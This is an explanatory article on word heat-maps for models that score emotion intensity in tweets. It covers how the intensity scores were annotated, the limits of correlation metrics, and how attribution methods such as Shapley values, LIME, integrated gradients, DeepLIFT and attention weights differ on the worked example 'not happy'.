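# Word heat-maps for models that score emotion intensity in text, and when they mislead

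## What does an emotion-intensity regressor predict, and what does a heat-map of it show?

An emotion-intensity regressor is a model that takes a short text and returns a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how strongly the text expresses one named emotion, such as anger or joy. Most work on emotion in text has instead sorted texts into categories, such as angry or not angry. An intensity score helps, say, a company that wants to answer its furious customers before its mildly irritated ones. Modern regressors are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one tweet scored 0.8 and another 0.3. A word heat-map is a popular way to try to explain a score. It shows the text with a colour behind each word, representing how much that word raised or lowered the score.

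The colours mean little unless the reader knows what the score represents, and the score comes from a more unusual process than its two decimal places suggest.

### Where the true scores come from

The task took its present form with *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, 2017), which released the first tweets with intensity scores for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Given a tweet and one of these emotions, a system estimates how much of that emotion the speaker feels, from 0 (the lowest amount) to 1 (the highest). A tweet's "true score" summarizes the guesses of annotators, who inferred the feeling from the text without asking the speaker. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, 2017), a report on a competition with the same data, says that annotators judged sarcastic tweets this way too. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and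 colleagues, 2025) uses the term "perceived emotion" for what most people would think the speaker felt.

To find emotional tweets, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez searched for 50 to 100 words per emotion from *Roget's Thesaurus* (such as "mad", "peeved" and "fury" for anger) and kept at most 50 tweets per word. The set has 7,097 tweets: 1,701 for anger, 2,252 for fear, 1,611 for joy and 1,533 for sadness. Of these, 1,030 are copies from which the researchers removed an emotion hashtag to see how the perceived intensity would change. The other 6,067 (85 per cent) each contain at least one search word. A model trained on this set can therefore score many tweets fairly well from single emotion words, so a heat-map that highlights those words may partly reflect how the tweets were collected.

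Asking people to score the emotion intensity of each tweet with a number works badly. One annotator may give a text 79 out of 100 and another 62, the same person may give a different score a week later, and some people hardly use the ends of the scale. Comparing texts is easier. *You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She's quite happy" and "He is extremely delighted", which are hard to score individually but trivial to rank by intensity. Best-worst scaling, the method behind the 2017 scores, relies on such comparisons.

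1. The researchers deal the tweets for one emotion into sets of four. They make twice as many sets as there are tweets, so that each tweet turns up in eight sets, and no two tweets meet more than once.
2. Three annotators look at each set. Each picks the tweet whose speaker feels the most of the emotion and the one whose speaker feels the least. Those two picks settle five of the six pairs in the set; only the order of the middle two stays open.
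3. For each tweet, the researchers take the percentage of times annotators picked it as "most" and subtract the percentage of times they picked it as "least".
4. The result lies between −100 and 100, and a linear rescaling brings it to the range from 0 to 1.

Each tweet appears in eight sets, and three annotators judge each set, so it receives 24 judgements. If annotators choose a tweet as "most angry" in 12 of them and "least angry" in 3, its score is 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 per cent, which rescales to (0.375 + 1) / 2, or about 0.69. If one annotator had chosen "least" instead of "most" in one set, the rescaled score would have been about 0.04 lower.

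People pick one "most" and one "least" from every set, so the scores for each emotion must average about 0.5 whatever the tweets are like. A score of 0.5 for anger therefore means that people picked the tweet as the angriest of four about as often as they picked it as the least angry, not that the tweet is "half angry". The researchers filled the pool by searching for angry words, and the same tweet would get a higher score in a calmer pool.

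Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez tested how repeatable the scores are by randomly splitting each set's annotations into two parts, computing all the scores separately from each part, and correlating the two lists. Averaged over 100 splits, the Pearson correlation was 0.797 for anger, 0.847 for sadness, 0.850 for fear and 0.882 for joy. These split-half reliabilities are a lower bound for the full data, because each part holds only about half of the judgements. The scores can still be noisy, especially for anger, and the noise ends up in the residual, which is the true score minus the predicted score and is positive when the model underestimates. Small residuals on single tweets are therefore not worth explaining.

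Best-worst scaling seems to improve machine annotation too. Bagdon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 annotate the tweets of the 2018 dataset, which reuses the 2017 tweets for training and adds new test tweets. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.781 on average under best-worst scaling, compared with 0.624 for the best rating scale on single tweets and 0.663 for the best rating scale on four tweets at a time. The comparison may slightly favor best-worst scaling, since the human scores also came from that method and used the same sets of four tweets.

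### What a good correlation leaves open

Researchers usually judge a regressor by Pearson correlation. On a plot of predictions against true scores, the correlation is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Any rising line gives a correlation of 1, even if the predictions don't equal the true scores, and four invented tweets illustrate why this is a problem.

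| | Tweet 1 | Tweet 2 | Tweet 3 | Tweet 4 | Pearson | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model A overrates every tweet by 0.2. Model B squeezes its predictions into half the true range, so it overrates the calm tweets and underrates the intense ones. By Pearson both are perfect. The last column holds the concordance correlation coefficient, which Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, use for this reason. With r for the Pearson correlation, S and s for the standard deviations of the true and predicted scores, and M and m for their means, it is

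concordance = 2rSs / (S² + s² + (M − m)²).

If the predictions and the true scores differ in mean or spread, the denominator grows relative to the numerator. Only predictions that equal the true scores reach 1.

Real systems show the same pattern, though less clearly. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, tried many ways of prompting a language model to estimate how pleasant a writer's mood was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of their set-ups had almost the same correlation on the development data, 0.661 and 0.657, but their mean absolute errors were 0.568 and 0.701. They had also found in early trials that the model tended to give overly strong values, and they told it to choose the weakest value that the text would support.

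Correlation also depends on the mix of test texts. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez report that the best system in the 2017 competition reached a correlation of 0.747 over all the test tweets but only 0.571 over those with a true score of 0.5 or more. Part of the higher figure came from telling calm tweets apart from intense ones, which helps much less when all the tweets are in the upper half of the scale.

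### The systems of 2025 and 2026

The 0.747 in 2017 came from an ensemble of neural networks with emotion dictionaries, and the organisers' baseline reached 0.66. More recent results come from Track B of Task 11 at SemEval-2025, part of a yearly series of competitions in language technology. Systems had to rate each emotion in a text as 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The organisers averaged the annotators' levels and rounded up, and they released levels only for datasets in which at least five people had annotated most of the texts. On the English data, the winning team, Pai, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.840 by combining several large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned copy of the older text encoder RoBERTa, reached 0.641. The best result in each of the eleven languages ranged from 0.650 for Algerian Arabic to 0.925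 for Russian. The texts and scales differ from those of 2017, so the difference between 0.747 and 0.840 doesn't show how much systems improved over those eight years.

Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems trained on their data may be unreliable on individual texts. This applies directly to heat-maps because each one shows a single text, whereas a correlation describes a whole test set.

Fabozzi and colleagues returned to a fine scale. They had ChatGPT write short conversational phrases, kept 1,177, and hired two annotators to score each from 0 to 100 on eight emotions. After fine-tuning on about 700 of these phrases, the language model Mistral-24B reached a concordance of 0.802 for anger, 0.805 for fear and 0.855 for sadness. GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, reached 0.647, 0.579 and 0.660. The researchers also trained RoBERTa regressors, one per emotion, which did far worse, with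 0.533 for anger and 0.001 for anxiety. They conclude that such encoders lack the flexibility for graded emotion. But the near-zero concordance for anxiety looks more like failed training on too few examples, and other results from 2026 are evidence against such a general conclusion.

Those results concern two broader quantities. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal runs from sluggish to excited. Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, asked participants to predict both, on scales from 1 to 9, for each thing that a review or post judges, such as the food in a restaurant. The true score was the mean of five raters' scores. On English restaurant reviews, the winner was an ensemble of fine-tuned encoders with separate outputs for valence and arousal. Its root-mean-square error over the two scales together was 1.10, against 2.15 for the large language model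 Kimi K2 with one example in its prompt. On laptop reviews it narrowly beat a fine-tuned language model, 1.241 to 1.243. The task scored systems by error rather than correlation, so a linear correction to the predictions could improve a system's score, though it could not raise a Pearson correlation. TeleAI, the runner-up on laptops, applied such a correction as its last step.

In SemEval-2026 Task 2, US service workers wrote about how they felt and rated their own mood. Hryhoryeva and colleagues won the part on current mood with GPT-5, with correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. A linear model on top of the encoder BERT reached 0.557 and 0.299. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, averaged 0.547 with RoBERTa and a dictionary of word ratings, compared with about 0.61 for GPT-5. All of these are well below the best English result of 2025, perhaps because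 a writer's words only partly convey their mood. The organisers measured mean absolute error as well as correlation, and the 2026 shared task at the ROCLING conference ranks entrants on both.

The older design, an encoder with a regression output, is more practical for heat-maps because it produces one number directly, and a researcher with a copy of the model can trace that number back to the words. A prompted model writes its answer as text. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that their prompted model predicted current mood better when it named an emotion and they looked up the matching numbers afterwards, which adds another step between the words and the score.

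### A heat-map of three words

An attribution is a signed number measuring how much one word raised or lowered the prediction, according to a given method. Attributions are simplest for a model that adds up a fixed amount for each word. For example, an invented anger regressor of this type would score the tweet "still furious lol" by adding the amounts for "still", "furious" and "lol".

Raised or lowered from where, though? One needs a starting point, and this is the baseline input: a stand-in for "no information" with which the method compares the text. Here it can be three padding symbols, the meaningless filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Say the model returns 0.40 for them. That output is the base value. (When the baseline input is a whole sample of other texts, the base value is the average output over the sample.) Now put the words in place of the padding:

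| | still | furious | lol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Colour | pale red | deep red | light blue |

The prediction is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.70. Red marks the words that raised the score, blue marks the word that lowered it, and a deeper colour means a larger effect. The three attributions add up to 0.30, which is the prediction minus the base value, a property called completeness. The map therefore accounts for the whole difference between 0.40 and 0.70, but it does not show the base value of 0.40, which is more than half of the prediction.

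The example resembles a real system. One version of the 2017 baseline system looked up the words of a tweet in eleven emotion and sentiment dictionaries, summed or counted the entries, and fed the totals to a linear regression. That is close to a sum over words, and its average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.66 for the best version when all the other features were available. A neural network's score is harder to divide among words. "Furious" adds a lot to the score of "I am furious" and perhaps nothing to that of "I am not furious", so the word has no fixed contribution, and any method needs a rule for dividing an effect that "not" and "furious" have only together.

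### Three things people want to know from the map

A reader who sees "furious" in red may want to know what the model used. A map shows this well if it is faithful, meaning that its attributions accurately reflect what the model computes. The map for the additive model above is perfectly faithful, because replacing "furious" with padding lowers the score by exactly 0.35.

Plausibility is how well the highlighted words match what a person would expect to matter. The map also does well here, since most people would point at "furious". But anyone with a list of anger words could produce the same map without running a model. If the regressor had taken its score from the length of the tweet, the map would be just as plausible but entirely unfaithful. A faithful map can also be implausible. For example, if "still" were frequent in the angry tweets of the training data, a faithful map would show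 it in red, and a reader would find that strange.

A heat-map does not show why a prediction missed, because its colours are computed without the annotators' score. The question comes up when someone prints the maps of bad predictions beside those of good ones, as Senarath and Thayasivam did for tweets in 2020. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 for "still furious lol" and the annotators' score is 0.45, so the residual is −0.25. The model may have given "furious", which is deep red on the map, too much weight, or it may have given "lol" too little. It may also be a Model A that overrates everything by 0.2, in which case most of the error is in the base value, which the map does not colour. Some of the error may be annotation noise. If the annotators' score had been 0.70, there would have been no error, and "furious" would still be the same deep red.

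## How is a score for each word computed?

Suppose a joy regressor returns 0.50 for an empty text, 0.80 for "happy", 0.45 for "not" and 0.30 for "not happy". On its own, "happy" raises the score by 0.30, but after "not" it lowers the score by 0.15. A heat-map of "not happy" has to colour "happy" using a single number, and the popular attribution methods give that number different signs.

It helps to write this invented regressor as a formula. Let a be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it contains "happy" and 0 otherwise. Then

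f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.05a + 0.3b − 0.45ab.

The last term is an interaction, which is zero unless both words are present. Without it, the regressor would add up a fixed amount for each word, and the attribution methods below would agree on −0.05 for "not" and +0.30 for "happy". The methods differ in how they share out the interaction's −0.45.

### Leaving one word out

The simplest method deletes a word and looks at how far the prediction moves:

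attribution of word i = f(whole text) − f(text without word i).

Deleting "happy" raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.45, so its score is −0.15. Deleting "not" raises it to 0.80, so its score is −0.50. Both words are colored blue. The scores add up to −0.65, but the prediction is only 0.20 below the base value of 0.50, so the method lacks completeness. Deleting either word removes the interaction between them, so the method counts that interaction twice. It needs only 21 predictions for a tweet of 20 words.

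Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, drew heat-maps of film-review sentences in this way, except that they measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, whereas scores from the formula above do not depend on the true score. A negative score in their heat-maps means that the model did better without the word. For example, "bonehead" got −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which annotators had labelled as strongly positive.

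Deleting one word at a time can hide the effect of words that duplicate each other. For example, an anger regressor might return 0.4 for an empty text and 0.8 for any text with "furious", "livid" or both. Deleting either word from "furious, livid" leaves the score at 0.8, so both words get zero and the map is blank.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this by also looking at what each word does when others are missing. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. One adds the words to the empty text in some order, notes how much each word changes the prediction when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. "Not happy" has two:

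| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "happy" | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| "happy", then "not" | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Average | −0.275 | +0.075 |

Now "happy" is faintly red. (The order affects only which words are present, not their positions in the text.) The attributions add up to −0.20, which equals the prediction minus the base value. In the anger example, "furious" and "livid" would get +0.20 each.

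For a text of n words, the general formula is

attribution of word i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when the words are put in random order.

Shapley proved that only this formula has four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out for prediction models in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The attributions must satisfy completeness, two words with interchangeable effects must get equal attributions, a word that never changes the output must get zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models must be the sums of their attributions. The proof also gives a shortcut for computing the attributions. Any regressor on a fixed set of words is a sum of terms like those in the formula for f, each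 of which counts only when every word in a certain group is present. The words in a group have interchangeable effects on its term, so they share it equally. The −0.45 term therefore contributes −0.225 to each of its two words, and "happy" gets a total of 0.30 − 0.225 = +0.075.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several attribution methods under the name SHAP and argued that all of them should aim for Shapley values. They also asked people to explain simple scores, such as a sickness score of 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For the patient with both symptoms, leaving one out gives −3 to each, whereas Shapley values give +1 to each. People's explanations agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME and DeepLIFT, the two other methods in the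 study. This is evidence of plausibility in a task where people had to divide credit for a total. It does not settle which method suits someone who wants to know what happens if the cough goes away.

The proof of uniqueness also assumes an agreed definition of the model's output when words are missing. A regressor always needs some input, so the missing words have to be replaced, and padding can produce a different map from words taken from other tweets.

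Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of word sets doubles with every extra word. A 20-word tweet has 2²⁰ sets, so one map needs about a million predictions. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, put the practical limit at 15 to 20 inputs for most problems. For longer texts, one can average each word's effect over a random sample of the orders in which words are added. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

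### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the regressor near one text with a simpler model and uses that model's coefficients as attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for both classifiers and regressors. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software works on text, as follows.

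1. It makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy it draws a random number of words, at least one, and deletes that many at random. If a word occurs twice in the text, both occurrences go.
2. It runs the regressor on every copy.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. If q is the share of distinct words missing, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − q))² / 2ν²), where ν sets the width of the neighbourhood and is 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks half of the words has a weight of 0.50, and one that lacks three quarters has a weight of 0.14.
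4. It fits a linear model that predicts the regressor's outputs from the words still present. With w for a copy's weight, y for the regressor's output, and z₁, z₂, … for the presence (1) or absence (0) of each word, it chooses the intercept c and the coefficients β₁, β₂, … that minimize Σ w (y − c − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ − …)² + λ(β₁² + β₂² + …). The last part is a penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters for texts of a few dozen words.

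Many versions then keep only a handful of words, so an uncoloured word in a LIME map may simply have missed the cut.

"Not happy" is too short to test LIME fairly, but it shows that the map depends on which copies LIME draws and how it weights them. Deletion can only produce "not", "happy" and the empty text. Without the penalty, a linear model fits these three exactly, with coefficients of −0.05 for "not" and +0.30 for "happy". Because no copy contains both words, the model is not fitted to "not happy" and predicts 0.75 for it, while the regressor returns 0.30. Adding the whole text to the sample and weighting all four texts equally would change the coefficients to −0.275 and +0.075.

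Mardaoui and Garreau found the same dependence in a longer text, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. They proved that the coefficients settle as the number of copies grows, but for long texts or narrow neighbourhoods their guarantee requires unreasonably many copies. In practice, repeated runs can give different maps. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this as a known weakness that has not stopped people from using LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau also showed that LIME recovers roughly the right contributions for a linear model. LIME needs no access to the regressor's internals, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

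Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the same kind of regression with different weights, and the coefficients become Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n words has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For a 20-word tweet, a copy with one word left and a copy with one word missing both have a weight of 0.05, while a copy with ten words left has a weight of about one millionth. For the empty text and the whole text the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match the regressor exactly on both. In the example, the attributions must therefore add up to −0.20. The unconstrained fit of −0.05 and +0.30 adds up to +0.25, and the regression removes the excess of 0.45 in equal parts, which gives −0.275 and +0.075. With all the word sets the result is exact. With a random sample of them it is an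 estimate.

### Gradient times input

The methods so far treat the regressor as a sealed box. With access to a neural network's insides, one can get a score for every word at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when one nudges each part of the input slightly. A word has no "slightly", but a network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and one can nudge those. The method multiplies each number x in a word's embedding by its slope and adds up the products:

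attribution of word i = Σ x × ∂f/∂x.

The cost is one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes.

In the example, a and b can stand in for embeddings if they may take any value from 0 to 1. The slope for "happy" is 0.3 − 0.45a, and the slope for "not" is −0.05 − 0.45b. At "not happy" both a and b are 1, so the attributions are −0.15 and −0.50, the same as those from leaving one word out. They match because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope equals the change in f as that variable goes from 0 to 1.

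Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope at one point can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives x a score of just 0.034. Emotion regressors are prone to this problem if they end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. The sigmoid flattens near both ends, so for the most intense tweets the gradient may be tiny for every word.

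### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with flat spots by averaging the slopes along a straight path from the baseline input to the text. With x′ for the baseline's value of an input number x,

attribution of x = (x − x′) × (average of ∂f/∂x along the path),

and a word's attribution is the sum over its embedding. On the path from the empty text to "not happy", a and b rise together from 0 to 1:

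| a = b = | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for "not" | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.275 |
| Slope for "happy" | +0.30 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.075 |

The averages equal the Shapley values. Gradient times input uses only the column for 1, where the slope for "happy" has already changed sign. Completeness holds because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. In practice, one averages over a finite number of points, which Sarpong and Commey put at 20 to 300. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. If the attributions do not add up to the prediction minus the base value, there are too few points.

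The agreement with Shapley values would hold for any regressor made of products of on-off switches, however many words interact, because both methods divide each product equally. It does not hold for neural networks in general. Here is a second regressor, built from a common part of neural networks called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

g(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.05a + 0.3b − 0.45 × max(0, 2a + b − 2).

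It returns 0.50, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30 for the same four texts, so no experiment with those texts could distinguish it from f, and its Shapley values are the same. Along the path, however, the ReLU stays at zero until a and b reach 2/3. It then contributes slopes of −0.90 for "not" and −0.45 for "happy", which average −0.30 and −0.15 over the whole path. The integrated gradients are therefore −0.35 for "not" and +0.15 for "happy". They differ from those of f only because of inputs partway between a word and nothing, which never occur in a tweet.

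Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that the straight path between the embedding of "good" and that of padding can cross regions far from every real word, where the network wasn't trained and may behave unpredictably. Their version bends the path towards real words. On a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small text encoder, this cut the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. The method also requires a search rule for choosing the path, and the two rules they tested gave different results.

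### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network, one on the text and one on a baseline input, and passes the difference in output back through the layers. Each unit of the network hands its share of the difference down to its own inputs. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, this is easy, because each input's part in the change is its weight times its own change. For a curved unit such as a ReLU, DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule uses the ratio

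multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in the unit's input.

Multiplying these ratios along the connections, as in the chain rule for slopes, gives an attribution for every word.

In the regressor g, the ReLU's input, 2a + b − 2, rises from −2 for the empty text to 1 for "not happy", a change of 3. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. "Not" caused 2 of the 3 units of input change and "happy" caused 1, so they receive 2/3 and 1/3 of the −0.45. This brings their attributions to −0.35 and +0.15, the same as with integrated gradients, and completeness holds again. The ratio covers the whole change between the two runs, so flat spots do less harm than they do with a slope.

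Deep SHAP repeats this with a background set, a sample of other texts that serve as baseline inputs, and averages:

attribution of word i = (1/m) × Σ (DeepLIFT attribution of word i against background text t),

where t runs over all m texts in the set. Lundberg and Lee's original version compared the input with a single baseline, the average of the background inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that for models with curved parts one should compute the attributions for each baseline separately and average at the end. The cost grows with the size of the background set, but a set of 100 texts still needs far fewer passes than the million predictions of exact Shapley values.

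Despite its name, Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values. For the regressor g, the exact values are −0.275 and +0.075, because the interaction needs both words and is split equally between them. The rescale rule instead splits it in proportion to each word's effect on the ReLU's input, and "not" has twice the effect. Chen and colleagues describe the rule as computing the joint effect of all the inputs to a nonlinear unit exactly, then distributing it among them in proportion. A deep network requires many such approximations in sequence. They proved that the result is exact if every part of the model is linear, but a single ReLU is enough to make it inexact, and a text regressor has thousands of nonlinear units. A user who needs true Shapley values for short tweets could compute them exactly for a few examples and check how far off Deep SHAP is.

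### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the layers, but it starts from the prediction itself rather than a difference. The output unit receives "relevance" equal to the prediction. Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units j that feed it:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ.

In the basic rule, zⱼₖ is the activation of unit j times its weight in unit k. A unit's bias, the constant in its sum, is treated as another input and also receives a share. Computing the word scores takes only one forward and one backward pass.

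For "not happy", the output of g is 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.30, and each of the four terms keeps its own value as relevance. The −0.45 from the ReLU is then divided among the parts of the ReLU's input, 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. "Not" receives 2/1 of it (−0.90), "happy" 1/1 (−0.45) and the constant −2/1 (+0.90). The totals are −0.95 for "not", −0.15 for "happy" and 1.40 for the constants. These add up to 0.30, but the heat-map can't show the largest part, because the constants don't belong to any word. Gradient times input gives the same scores for g.

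Letzgus and colleagues note this match and describe the basic rule's scores as typically noisy. They recommend a variant that boosts positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ. As γ grows, the constant −2 in the ReLU has less effect, and the attributions move towards −0.35 and +0.15. "Happy" changes colour again, this time because of the user's choice of γ. They report that a larger γ, especially in lower layers, brings the results closer to Shapley values, as it does in this example.

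Most current text models are transformers, and the rule above is incomplete for them. Their attention layers multiply attention weights by word vectors, and both depend on the words, so the method needs another rule for dividing a product between its factors. One can treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance through the vectors, or give each factor half. The choice changes the scores even in the product formula f, measured from the base value. If one treats "not" as a constant in the term −0.45ab, the whole term goes to "happy", which scores −0.15, while "not" scores −0.05. Splitting the term equally gives the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey count relevance propagation for transformers among the standard methods and describe a form that passes the score back through both the attention and the other layers while keeping the total constant at each layer.

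### Why "happy" can be red or blue

The table shows the results for "not happy", with "not" first in each pair. The last column gives the computation needed for a 20-word tweet, counting a forward and a backward pass together as one pass.

| Method | Product formula f | ReLU regressor g | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out | −0.50, −0.15 | −0.50, −0.15 | 21 predictions |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.275, +0.075 | −0.275, +0.075 | about 1 million predictions |
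| LIME (deleted copies only, no penalty) | −0.05, +0.30 | −0.05, +0.30 | 5,000 predictions |
| Gradient times input | −0.50, −0.15 | −0.95, −0.15 | 1 pass |
| Integrated gradients | −0.275, +0.075 | −0.35, +0.15 | 20 to 300 passes |
| DeepLIFT, one baseline | | −0.35, +0.15 | 1 pass, plus 1 prediction for the baseline |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | | −0.95, −0.15 | 1 pass |

A blue "happy" and a red "happy" can both be correct. Leaving one word out gives "happy" −0.15 because deleting it and keeping "not" raises the joy score from 0.30 to 0.45. The Shapley value of +0.075 is the word's share of the difference in score between the empty text and "not happy". It averages the effect of adding "happy" with and without "not", and "happy" raises the score more without "not" than it lowers it with "not". The −0.15 is useful for seeing how rewording a tweet would change its score, while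 the +0.075 is useful for an account of the whole score that adds up. The difference between the two values depends partly on the baseline input, since the Shapley value of "happy" would also be −0.15 if the baseline were "not" instead of the empty text.

A reader who thinks the red "happy" means that deleting the word would lower the score will be wrong, and the map gives no warning. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both treat missing words the same way and use the same baseline. Otherwise, it may reflect only the choice of method. Such disagreements are common. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

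The regressor adds 0.30 for "happy", subtracts 0.05 for "not" and subtracts another 0.45 for the pair, so no single number for "happy" can describe what it does. Some methods also score pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of Shapley values, would return exactly those three numbers. But a 20-word tweet has 190 pairs, and a map that colours single words can't show them.

### Attention weights

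An attention layer replaces a set of word vectors with their weighted average, using positive weights that add up to 1. The network computes these weights anyway, so a heat-map can use them without extra computation. The NTUA-SLP system, an entry in the 2018 competition on emotion in tweets, displayed its attention weights for emotion intensity as word heat-maps, where darker words had larger weights.

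Attention weights differ from attributions. They have no sign, so "not" and "happy" would both appear in shades of the same colour even if one raised the joy score and the other lowered it. A large weight on a vector that later layers don't use has no effect on the prediction. Earlier layers have also usually mixed information between words before the network computes the weighted average, so the vector for "happy" may already carry information about "not".

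Jain and Wallace started a dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared attention weights in text classifiers with gradients and with the effects of leaving words out, and often found only weak agreement. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. If two different maps fit the same prediction, it is hard to say that either one shows the reason for it.

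Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time, detached from the rest of the network. A fairer test would train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention, which is harder. They also argued that an explanation can be useful even if others are possible. Sarpong and Commey summarize this position as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis about the model, to be tested further.

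The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because neither showed that attention weights measure how much each word moved the output. Attention rollout, a later method for transformers, follows the weights through all the layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and I, the identity matrix, stands for the part of each word's vector that bypasses the attention layer. This accounts for the mixing of words, but it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, and it leaves out everything the network does between attention layers. Relevance propagation, another later method, covers those other parts too, and its scores add up to the output. Attention weights seem a poor basis for a regressor's heat-map, because the direction of an effect matters as much as its size.

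### Software

Three open-source Python libraries cover most of these methods. Captum works with models written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, and includes integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, variants of SHAP and the removal of single inputs. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the library on a regression model for house prices as well as on text classifiers. The SHAP library, which comes from Lundberg and Lee's work, includes Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP. The newest library, Interpreto, handles language models from the Hugging Face platform. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes ten attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, and shows a LIME map in which "thrilled" drives a prediction of joy.

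Most examples for these tools explain a classifier, which returns one number per class, and the user picks which class to explain. To explain a regressor with methods that only run the model, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, the user needs a function that takes a list of texts and returns one score for each. If a library requires a class number, the user enters 0, which is the regressor's only output. Poché and colleagues name only classification and text generation as Interpreto's tasks, but a Hugging Face regressor is normally a sequence classifier with one output, so it has the form that Interpreto requires.

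If a model has only one output, applying a softmax before computing the attributions makes them all zero. Classifiers often end in a softmax, which rescales the outputs so that they add up to 1, so a single output always becomes 1, whatever the text. Interpreto avoids this by explaining the raw outputs by default. If the regressor ends in a sigmoid, it is best to explain the number after the sigmoid, because the attributions are then in the same units as the intensity score.

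Gradient methods can't compute slopes for words directly, because words enter the network as whole-number codes. The software must instead compute an attribution for each number in a word's embedding and add these up. Many models also split rare words into pieces, so the user has to add up the pieces' attributions unless the library does it. Interpreto gives scores for whole words by default.

If a prompted language model answers "0.7", Interpreto can colour the words in the prompt by their effect on one piece of that answer, such as the "7". The colours show which words made the model likely to write that digit, which is different from showing which words raised the intensity.

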